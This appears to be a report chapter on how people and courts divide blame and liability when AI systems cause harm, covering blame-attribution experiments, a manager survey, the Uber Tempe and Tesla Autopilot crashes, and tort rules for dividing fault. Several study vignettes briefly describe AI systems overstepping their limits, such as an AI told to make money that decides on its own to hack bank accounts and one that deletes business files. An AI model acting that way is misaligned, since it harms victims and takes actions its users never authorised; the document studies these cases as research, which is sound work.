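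The participants were 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a confidential manuscript that leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system, and business files that an AI system deleted. The editor is the closest to a human reviewer, because he was answerable for work he had given to an AI system. Before starting, participants learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on lack of care, causation and foreseeability.

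The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the 100% among the other three. In the third, participants learned legal rules that turn percentages of fault into payments, then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed what the deployer and the user might have to pay.

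In the first phase, 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The AI got some of the fault in 97 of 389 judgments, each judgment being one participant's answer on one case. One participant gave 65% of the fault to the system that had deleted the files and none to the company behind it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". People who thought of the AI systems in their own lives as having plans or feelings were barely more likely than others to blame the AI.

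The researchers use the term *blame leakage* for cases where the AI is removed from the list and its share of the blame goes to the user or the victim. Measuring it requires deciding where that share should have gone. In the first phase, three participants gave the same answers about the leaked manuscript: 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their answers differed from one another once the AI was off the list.

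| Second-phase answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage if the deployer should take the AI's whole share | Leakage if all three shares should grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

By one standard, the deployer should take on all the blame that people gave its AI system. If the deployer started with *d* points and the AI with *a*, the deployer should end with *d* + *a*, here 55, and any shortfall has leaked to someone else. By the other standard, the AI's share is removed and the remaining shares are scaled up to total 100 again, so the deployer should end with 100*d*/(100 − *a*), here about 47. The second participant gave this answer, which counts as leakage only by the first standard. The third participant's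 answer counts as leakage by both, because the deployer ended with less than its original *d* points.

Nguyen and colleagues ignored shifts smaller than one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger. They found leakage in 71 of 97 judgments (73%) on the first standard and in 26 of 95 (27%) on the second. The second standard cannot be applied to the two judgments that gave the AI all the fault. The percentages differ because the standards assume different things about what deployers owe, so a larger sample would not close the gap. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee will prefer the higher figure. The lower figure is better evidence that people treat users and victims more harshly than before, because in the 45 judgments that showed leakage only on the first standard, those parties gained no more of the fault than their original shares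 would predict.

Both percentages leave out people who never blamed the AI. Of all 389 judgments, 18% showed leakage by the first standard and 7% by the second. By the second standard, the user gained blame in 16 judgments and the victim in 13, including three in which both did. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing anything new about the AI, so some people may have changed their minds anyway.

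*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that when people blame a machine, their reaction contains useful information. It distinguishes complaints that nobody understands how a system works, that it left people unable to intervene, and that it crossed a moral line. For example, "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an institution has given the system authority that a person should have kept. The paper is an opinion piece without new data, and its categories will often overlap. But the leakage results give some support to the worry about simply correcting people who blame a machine. If an inquiry tells them only that a machine cannot be at fault, some will shift the blame to whoever used it. It would be better to ask them what the machine did wrong and then find out who allowed it to do that.

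The third phase tested whether people adjust their findings of fault once they know the financial consequences. Some rules have a cliff, where a small difference in fault greatly changes who pays. A victim with even 1% of the fault may lose all compensation, or a defendant just over a threshold may have to pay everyone's share. Participants who learned such a rule moved across its threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only rules without a cliff. None of the four cliff rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

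None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to trigger the rule, by assuming that the company had assured the editor the manuscript would be safe. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. These participants may have been protecting the victim, but ten crossings are too few to say much about motives. The test was also weak for some rules. For the rule that bars any victim with some fault, only 23% of the judgments tested began on the unfavourable side of the threshold and close enough to it for a small change to matter.

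### Adding a developer to the story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, added a party to the list, whereas Nguyen and colleagues removed one. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants from Britain and the United States rated how much each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They could therefore rate one party higher without rating another lower, which is not possible when people divide 100% among the parties.

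When the story included only the user and the AI, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 74 and the user 50. If the user had ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the loss as the AI, although the developer had acted much earlier. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell significantly. The drop was smaller in the version with a malicious user, in which the developer had discovered the danger and released the system anyway to beat competitors.

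The fall is more striking because the new story also mentioned that the user had left the system unsupervised. People blame reviewers for that kind of omission, so mentioning it would be expected to raise the ratings. Apparently the developer's failure to test outweighed it.

Carro and Lagnado's next experiment casts doubt on their conclusion that adding a human actor changes only how people judge the other humans. They left out the developer and split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though no person had been added. A simpler explanation is that people blame the user less whenever the list of contributors gets longer, even if the additions are software. If so, a developer or deployer that describes its system as a long chain of components may make everyone involved with it look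 less responsible.

Carro and Lagnado compared the user's ratings across experiments with separately recruited participants, so both results may partly reflect differences between the groups. The average age was about 38 in the original group and 45 or 46 in the later ones, and the groups may have differed in other ways too. Settling the matter would require randomly assigning people to versions of the story with and without a developer.

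Experiments disagree on whether people generally blame humans or machines more. In an influential 2020 study, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with work by Franklin and colleagues, whose participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Carro and Lagnado found that blame also depends on the role each party plays. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the banks, the person's average blame was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People seem to expect more of a human than of an AI in the same position, but they blame whoever chose the harmful step more than whoever set a harmless goal.

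### How overseers judge themselves

Participants in all these experiments judged somebody else. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people took the reviewer's place and then judged themselves. They watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that got into difficulty, and for each one had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen listed six actions, but an AI greyed out those it considered unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last video every action led to a crash, including those the AI had approved, so participants who chose one were accepting a wrong output.

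Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. All participants could also reject every option, but those with one action did so in only about 3% of their decisions, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

People with two or more options felt more responsible for the final crash than people with one, although none of the options would have prevented it. Some may have been thinking of drones they had crashed earlier through their own bad choices, and the groups did differ in this. Still, the result suggests that a deployer could keep its reviewers feeling responsible by leaving them a useless second option. The researchers warn designers against this. They also found that greying out actions improved decisions only when a single action was left, so the safest design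 in their task left the reviewer no choice.

Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in every group, even when they felt less responsible themselves. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI, but the results report a significant difference in the AI's ratings between participants with one available action and those with six. The questionnaire did not cover the deployer, which in a real company would decide whether to restrict the reviewer's choices this way. It is also unknown whether outsiders would excuse a reviewer with one option as readily as the reviewers excused themselves, and the outsiders' view would matter more in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing.

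### Managers who disagree

Many failures never reach a court, and a manager decides who is held responsible. Researchers at the Wharton School and the consulting firm GBK Collective asked managers about this in a survey published as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter of the managers would hold the employee using the AI responsible, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

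Entrepreneur also describes an incident that shows how each answer can be right. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The source is an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so benefits from such warnings. The employee probably wrote the faulty instructions, but a manager may have allowed the system to send emails without approval, and a risk team could have insisted on testing it with a few customers first. Survey respondents may also have confused fault with accountability.

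Most of the companies surveyed have someone in the reviewer's position, so the disagreement does not come from leaving people out of the process. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that just 17% of companies let AI agents act autonomously. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg, adds that 48% of the managers require a person's approval before the AI's work takes effect, and 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts. But Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the survey, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible for a serious error, the most common reply was that they had never thought about it. If a company first considers the question after an accident, everyone involved will have a reason to name someone else.

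### From vignettes to real cases

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally and one met more of the other conditions, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. People seem to rank the parties by something like the conditions for fair blame. But when two parties met exactly the same conditions, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, so other factors may considerably affect how much blame each party gets.

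An alarm from the AI, a second reading and the AI's error rate all changed how people judged the same missed bleed. The list of people they can blame probably affects their judgment too. Participants blamed the user less when the story included a developer, and they blamed some users more when it left out the AI. If so, an inquiry that opens with "Did the reviewer do her job?" will tend to find more fault with her than one that asks about everyone who influenced the outcome. None of these experiments tests this for an assigned reviewer. An experiment could test it by letting jurors in the brain-bleed case also find against the hospital for its workload.

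Participants were also told facts that are usually in dispute. In the radiology experiments, they knew that the bleed was real and that the patient had suffered as a result, which makes any miss look more obvious than it was at the time. Bernstein and colleagues did not test the same miss with a patient who came to no harm. They varied what participants knew about the AI's error rate but not about the radiologist's, although a single miss is hard to interpret without it.

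Nguyen and colleagues, Carro and Lagnado, and the drone researchers all recruited participants through Prolific. Paid online participants are not a random sample of jurors, and they are even less representative of people who run accident investigations or hospital boards. Bernstein and colleagues deliberately recruited laypeople because they wanted to predict jurors' judgments. But a juror spends days on a case, sees the scan and hears experts for both sides explain it. Reactions to one paragraph about a radiologist are a much better guide to how people react to a news story than to how jurors decide.

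Real jurors also deliberate, which could make these differences smaller or larger. Suppose that a jury of twelve always follows the majority on its first vote, and that each juror votes independently at the rates Bernstein and colleagues found for the bleed. A majority would initially vote against the radiologist in 56% of such juries if no AI was involved, and in 92% if the AI had found the bleed. The gap would grow from 17 points between individual jurors to 36 points between juries. But a single juror who points out that the program raises many false alarms might persuade the rest, much as disclosing the error rate did.

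Most malpractice cases end in private settlements before they reach a jury, according to Penn State, which is one reason the researchers used invented cases. Lawyers negotiate these settlements based on what they think a jury would do. If they believe jurors punish anyone who contradicts a correct AI, a radiologist who dismissed an alarm will start from a weaker position, even if a real jury would not have held it against her.

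## Two fatal car crashes in which fault was divided differently

In two fatal American crashes, the legal system had to judge a person who was supposed to be watching a car drive itself. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its operator was looking down, and prosecutors charged only the operator. A Tesla killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, and a jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

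### The last six seconds in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The approaching car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, so Uber was both developer and deployer. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver's seat. The times below come from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

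| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
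| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It assigned each object to a class, then predicted a path from that class and the object's earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had good reason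 to expect such crossings, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers.

By the time the software recognised an emergency, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the software to wait one second in such cases, to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

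A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that immediate full braking would have removed most of the car's speed. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began. At the hardest braking that police thought possible on that road, it needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph, plus the distance it would travel while the brakes reached full force.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Both companies said that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have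 missed Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

### Who had decided what

Vasquez's choices that evening came after a series of decisions by other people, some of them made years earlier.

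| Decision | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Allow tests on public roads without an application | Arizona's governor | August 2015 |
| Leave developers' safety self-assessments voluntary | The federal road-safety regulator | 2016 and 2017 |
| Switch off the Volvo's warning and brakes during automated driving | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation | Before the crash; the NTSB gives no date |
| Hold back emergency braking for one second, and not brake hard merely to soften a crash | Uber | Before the crash; the NTSB gives no date |
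| Replace two operators with one | Uber | September to October 2017 |
| Review videos of operators only occasionally | Uber's managers in Tempe | At least April 2017 to February 2018 |
| Place a personal phone in the console | Vasquez | About 15 minutes before the drive |
| Cross away from a crosswalk | Herzberg | Seconds before the crash |

The NTSB describes Vasquez's sleep, traffic violations and eye movements in detail, but it attributes Uber's decisions to the company's self-driving division rather than to particular managers. Naming only the division is enough for recommending changes to a company, but the public can't learn from this who should explain the decision to remove the second operator.

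Before that decision, one operator watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, made notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified note-taking and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do. The change also removed a second person who could have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties.

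Uber could check on operators by watching recordings from the cameras facing them, but it told investigators that managers did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a violation. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, nobody can calculate how common phone use was. But after finding 18 cases through occasional checks, the company should have known that a rule alone was not working. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

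### Whether the operator deserved the blame

The case for blaming Vasquez is strong. She had a clear duty to watch the road, and she had completed three weeks of training and 73 automated trips around the route. She could have taken control at once by touching the brake or the wheel. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

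She also spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned operators from using their phones, and Arizona law banned drivers from viewing a video display. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such activity.

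Automation complacency may excuse some loss of attention, but it is a much weaker excuse for putting a phone in the console before setting off. The NTSB called one long glance by the operator "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and her distraction as a whole "a typical effect of automation complacency", and both descriptions may be true.

Uber also had good reason to expect an operator to stop watching. Researchers had shown long before the crash that people who monitor automation become complacent, and Uber had already caught operators using their phones. Yet it removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which left one person's attention as the main protection against mistakes by unfinished software. If the Volvo simulations are even roughly right, Herzberg would probably have survived with that braking system on, even if Vasquez had been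 just as distracted.

Vasquez therefore only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She had no say in the design, but she controlled the brake and wheel and could have kept her eyes on the road. She deserved blame, and so did the people at Uber who made the system depend so heavily on her. The problem is that only she faced criminal punishment.

### From "probable cause" to a guilty plea

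The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

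Press reports of Vasquez's prosecution later called her inattention the "main cause". The NTSB had listed it first, and a short news story may have room for only one cause. But the NTSB's term was "probable" cause, which describes how confident investigators are. Calling her inattention the "main" cause implies that they compared the causes and found hers the largest. The NTSB does not assign fault, and it did not say how much each cause contributed. According to the abstract of its report, the investigation focused on Uber's safety culture and the need for rules on testing. None of its six recommendations concerned Vasquez. Two went to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber.

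In March 2019, before the NTSB adopted its report that November, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that she had found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. The prosecutor for neighbouring Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had passed her the case because of a conflict of interest, since that office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Polk did not explain her finding in detail, but she recommended that the police ask an expert what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

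The state of the law may have contributed to her decision. Prosecutors could point to rules that Vasquez appeared to have broken, but few rules applied to Uber. Arizona did not require a safety plan for tests with a person in the car, and the federal regulator had set no standards for automated driving systems. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that decisions about software and staffing, made by various people over many months, amounted to a crime.

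The case then returned to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no criminal jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided the fault in their case.

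### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. By the time it resumed them in December 2018, it had reversed most of the decisions that the NTSB criticised. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalking and no longer waited before emergency braking.

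Uber also left the Volvo's own warning and braking systems on. It had solved the radar conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. The obstacle that had justified turning off this layer of protection took at most nine months to overcome, though a later fix doesn't prove that the original decision was careless.

In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it dropped the one-second wait. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where sudden braking is less dangerous than at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe. The NTSB wrote that the changes in supervision began to address the problems. Uber expected its full safety management system to take four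 to five years, but it agreed to sell the self-driving division in December 2020, before the system could have been finished.

### The Tesla verdict in Miami

The driver in the Florida crash was a customer, not an employee. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S at night with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. According to Carrier Management (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

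Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued McGee separately, and he settled before the trial (Fortune, 2025). They also sued Tesla in a federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, but Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. Stempel (2025) reports that she gave weight to McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely, but in her view this did not automatically make him solely responsible. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed those of defective design and failure to warn to go to trial.

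In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share came to $23.1 million. Its share of the damages owed to Benavides Leon's estate was $19.5 million. According to CBT News, the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, bringing the total to about $243 million. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of that sum, so someone who hears only the total could think the jury blamed Tesla more than McGee.

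The jurors did not publish their reasons, but the dispute after the trial shows what evidence they had. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) describes three alleged design defects. Autopilot could be used on roads outside the conditions Tesla had designed it for. It checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but not whether his eyes were on the road. Its automatic braking responded only to vehicles in the car's lane.

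Both sides could use the result of the hands-on-wheel check. The car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, although he was searching for his phone. Tesla treats this as proof that McGee was in control. It also supports the plaintiffs' complaint, because a driver can pass the check while looking at the floor. McGee's car had previously locked him out of Autopilot several times for taking his hands off the wheel, so Tesla's own system had recorded earlier misuse.

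The plaintiffs could also point out that the car had detected the parked SUV. Tesla responds that the detection occurred in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Tesla also says that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and perhaps more crashes, a concern similar to Uber's.

Tesla's best argument is that better monitoring would not have prevented the crash, because McGee was determined to find his phone. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla says that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. It also says that only one model on the market restricted driver assistance to mapped roads, and only four used a camera to monitor drivers. McGee knew the road and the stop sign, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The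 plaintiffs' case is stronger if Autopilot made him feel safe enough to keep searching, and his testimony supports that. Neither side could show directly what he would have done in a car with different safeguards.

Jurors also heard evidence about Tesla's broader conduct, including Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car. Tesla says this evidence was irrelevant and turned the jury against it, and notes that Bloom had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed data in bad faith. In closing, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The name and Musk's public statements are relevant to what a driver might expect from Autopilot. The data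 dispute has much less to do with why McGee crashed, though it could easily have made jurors angry enough to raise the punitive damages.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the appeal, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The plaintiffs answered that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. In its most recent filing, Tesla again blames the driver's recklessness, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The appeal is still pending.

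### Why the results differed

The proceedings in the two cases asked different questions and could hold different people responsible.

| Proceeding | Question | Who could be held responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB inquiry, Tempe | What caused the crash, and how can others be prevented? | Nobody, though it could name anyone as a cause | Operator's distraction as probable cause; Uber, Herzberg and Arizona contributed |
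| Criminal case, Arizona | Did the defendant commit a crime? | Vasquez, after Polk had cleared Uber | Guilty plea and probation |
| Civil trial, Miami | Did Tesla's design or warnings help cause the harm, and what was its share? | Tesla, with a share set aside for McGee | 33% for Tesla, 67% for McGee |

A criminal court can convict or acquit Vasquez, but it can't divide fault between her and an uncharged company. Criminal charges also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff usually needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The Miami jury could treat McGee as reckless and still hold Tesla responsible for part of the harm. McGee had settled, so Tesla was the only party the jury could order to pay.

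The plaintiffs in Miami had a financial reason to investigate Tesla, and they hired experts to explain what it could have done differently. In Arizona the NTSB did much of that work, but federal law bars its crash reports from evidence in civil suits for damages over those crashes, so lawyers suing Uber would have had to prove the same failings with other evidence. The parties in Miami also argued before trial over NTSB reports and evidence of other Autopilot crashes, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

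The results don't match how much control each company had over its driver. Uber trained Vasquez, set her shifts, decided she would work alone and had a camera pointed at her. Tesla wrote McGee's instructions and designed the checks on his attention, but it didn't employ him or send him out on that road. If control over the driver were all that mattered, Uber should have fared worse than Tesla. A civil jury might well have given Uber a larger share than 33%, but because of the early settlement, no jury decided its share.

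Two cases do not show that criminal courts generally blame operators and civil juries blame makers. The cases differed in the type of court, the driver's relationship to the company, the technology and the drivers' behaviour, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one difference. Civil juries have also reached different verdicts about the same product. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The driver in that case had been drinking and was himself a plaintiff, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, and a jury may sympathise more with bystanders. Fortune notes that suits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, so the few that reach a verdict may not resemble the rest.

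## How courts, statutes and contracts divide liability

In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, an injured person can usually bring claims against several parties over one accident, and against the same company on more than one ground. If Elaine Herzberg's family had gone to trial against Uber, they could have blamed both the operator and the company. A reviewer's failure to act strengthens some of these claims and weakens others.

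### Four routes to compensation

Suppose the patient's family sues over the tumour that the program and the radiologist both missed.

| Claim | What the family must prove | When her inaction helps | When it gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's negligence | She owed the patient a duty of care, fell below a competent radiologist's standard and so caused a foreseeable harm | A competent colleague would have seen the tumour | Competent colleagues would have missed it too |
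| Employer's liability for staff | She was an employee and was negligent in the course of her work | She was careless, so the hospital pays even if it did nothing wrong itself | She took proper care |
| Deployer's own negligence | The hospital chose, staffed or supervised the system carelessly, and this contributed to the death | The quota made such misses likely | She ignored a warning that she had time to check, so more staff would not have helped |
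| Maker's product liability | The program was a product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and the defect contributed to the death | The design encouraged reviewers to approve wrong results | The maker told hospitals to have every scan read independently, and she did not do so |

The first claim can succeed even when it would be unfair to blame the person sued. Courts compare a professional with a competent member of the profession and make limited allowance for her tiredness. A reviewer given a quota of twenty seconds a scan may therefore be liable for a mistake even if the quota excuses her morally.

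Any of the four claims can fail for lack of causation. If the patient had a 40% chance of surviving with prompt treatment, many courts would award nothing for the death, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Some American states, however, compensate families for the lost chance.

The second and third claims conflict, since one depends on the radiologist having been careless and the other is stronger if she was overloaded. Lawyers can plead both and let the court decide. A hospital that employs her gains little in court by calling her careless, because it must pay for her carelessness as well as its own. A hospital gains much more if she is an independent contractor, because it is then usually not liable for her carelessness, although courts make exceptions.

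American law has been unclear about whether AI software counts as a product. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that courts are starting to treat it as one, and that a Florida federal court let product claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025. In American drug and medical device cases, a maker can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then has to protect the patient. The developer of a scan-reading program would want the same rule. But if the developer could foresee that busy radiologists would approve nearly everything, their approval is one of the ways its product fails. The Miami jury that divided fault between Tesla and an inattentive driver evidently did not think his inattention excused the company.

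### How much care a deployer owes

A hospital is negligent only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* analyses this with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

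Suppose the hypothetical office, where one reviewer lets 264 errors through each year, could hire a second full-time reviewer for $100,000 a year. If she caught 60% of the errors the first reviewer missed, she would prevent about 158 a year. Hiring her would be worthwhile if the average error did more than about $630 of harm. But the remaining errors are probably harder to catch, and if she caught only 20% of them, the threshold would rise to about $1,900. The harm from a missed tumour easily exceeds either figure, but the harm from a mistake in a small expense claim may not.

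Htin thinks the formula breaks down if a program detects patterns no human can see, because the burden of checking it then approaches infinity. That is true for the radiologist, but the hospital could compare the program's results with later biopsies or decline to buy it, and the burden of either is finite. Htin's own proposal also places the duty on organisations. He would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human abilities or training that person for the system's failures.

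### Who bears an unpaid share

Suppose a court values a loss at $1 million and finds the deployer 50% at fault, the developer 30% and an independent reviewer 20%. The reviewer has no money or insurance. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $1 million from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others.

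| Rule | Victim receives | Deployer bears | Developer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several; victim collects from the deployer | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | None |
| Joint and several; victim collects from the developer | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | None |
| Joint and several; court spreads the reviewer's share in proportion | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 | None |

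In the second and third rows, the company that paid the victim recovers the other company's share but cannot recover the reviewer's $200,000 share. In the last row, the companies split that $200,000 50 to 30, so the deployer pays $125,000 more and the developer pays $75,000 more.

Several liability gives both companies a reason to blame the reviewer. If the deployer persuades the jury to shift 20 percentage points of fault from itself to her, it saves $200,000 and the victim loses $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the companies would still pay $1 million between them, so the shift could only change how they split it. In the experiments, people's judgments of a radiologist changed with what they knew about the AI, which suggests that such efforts could work.

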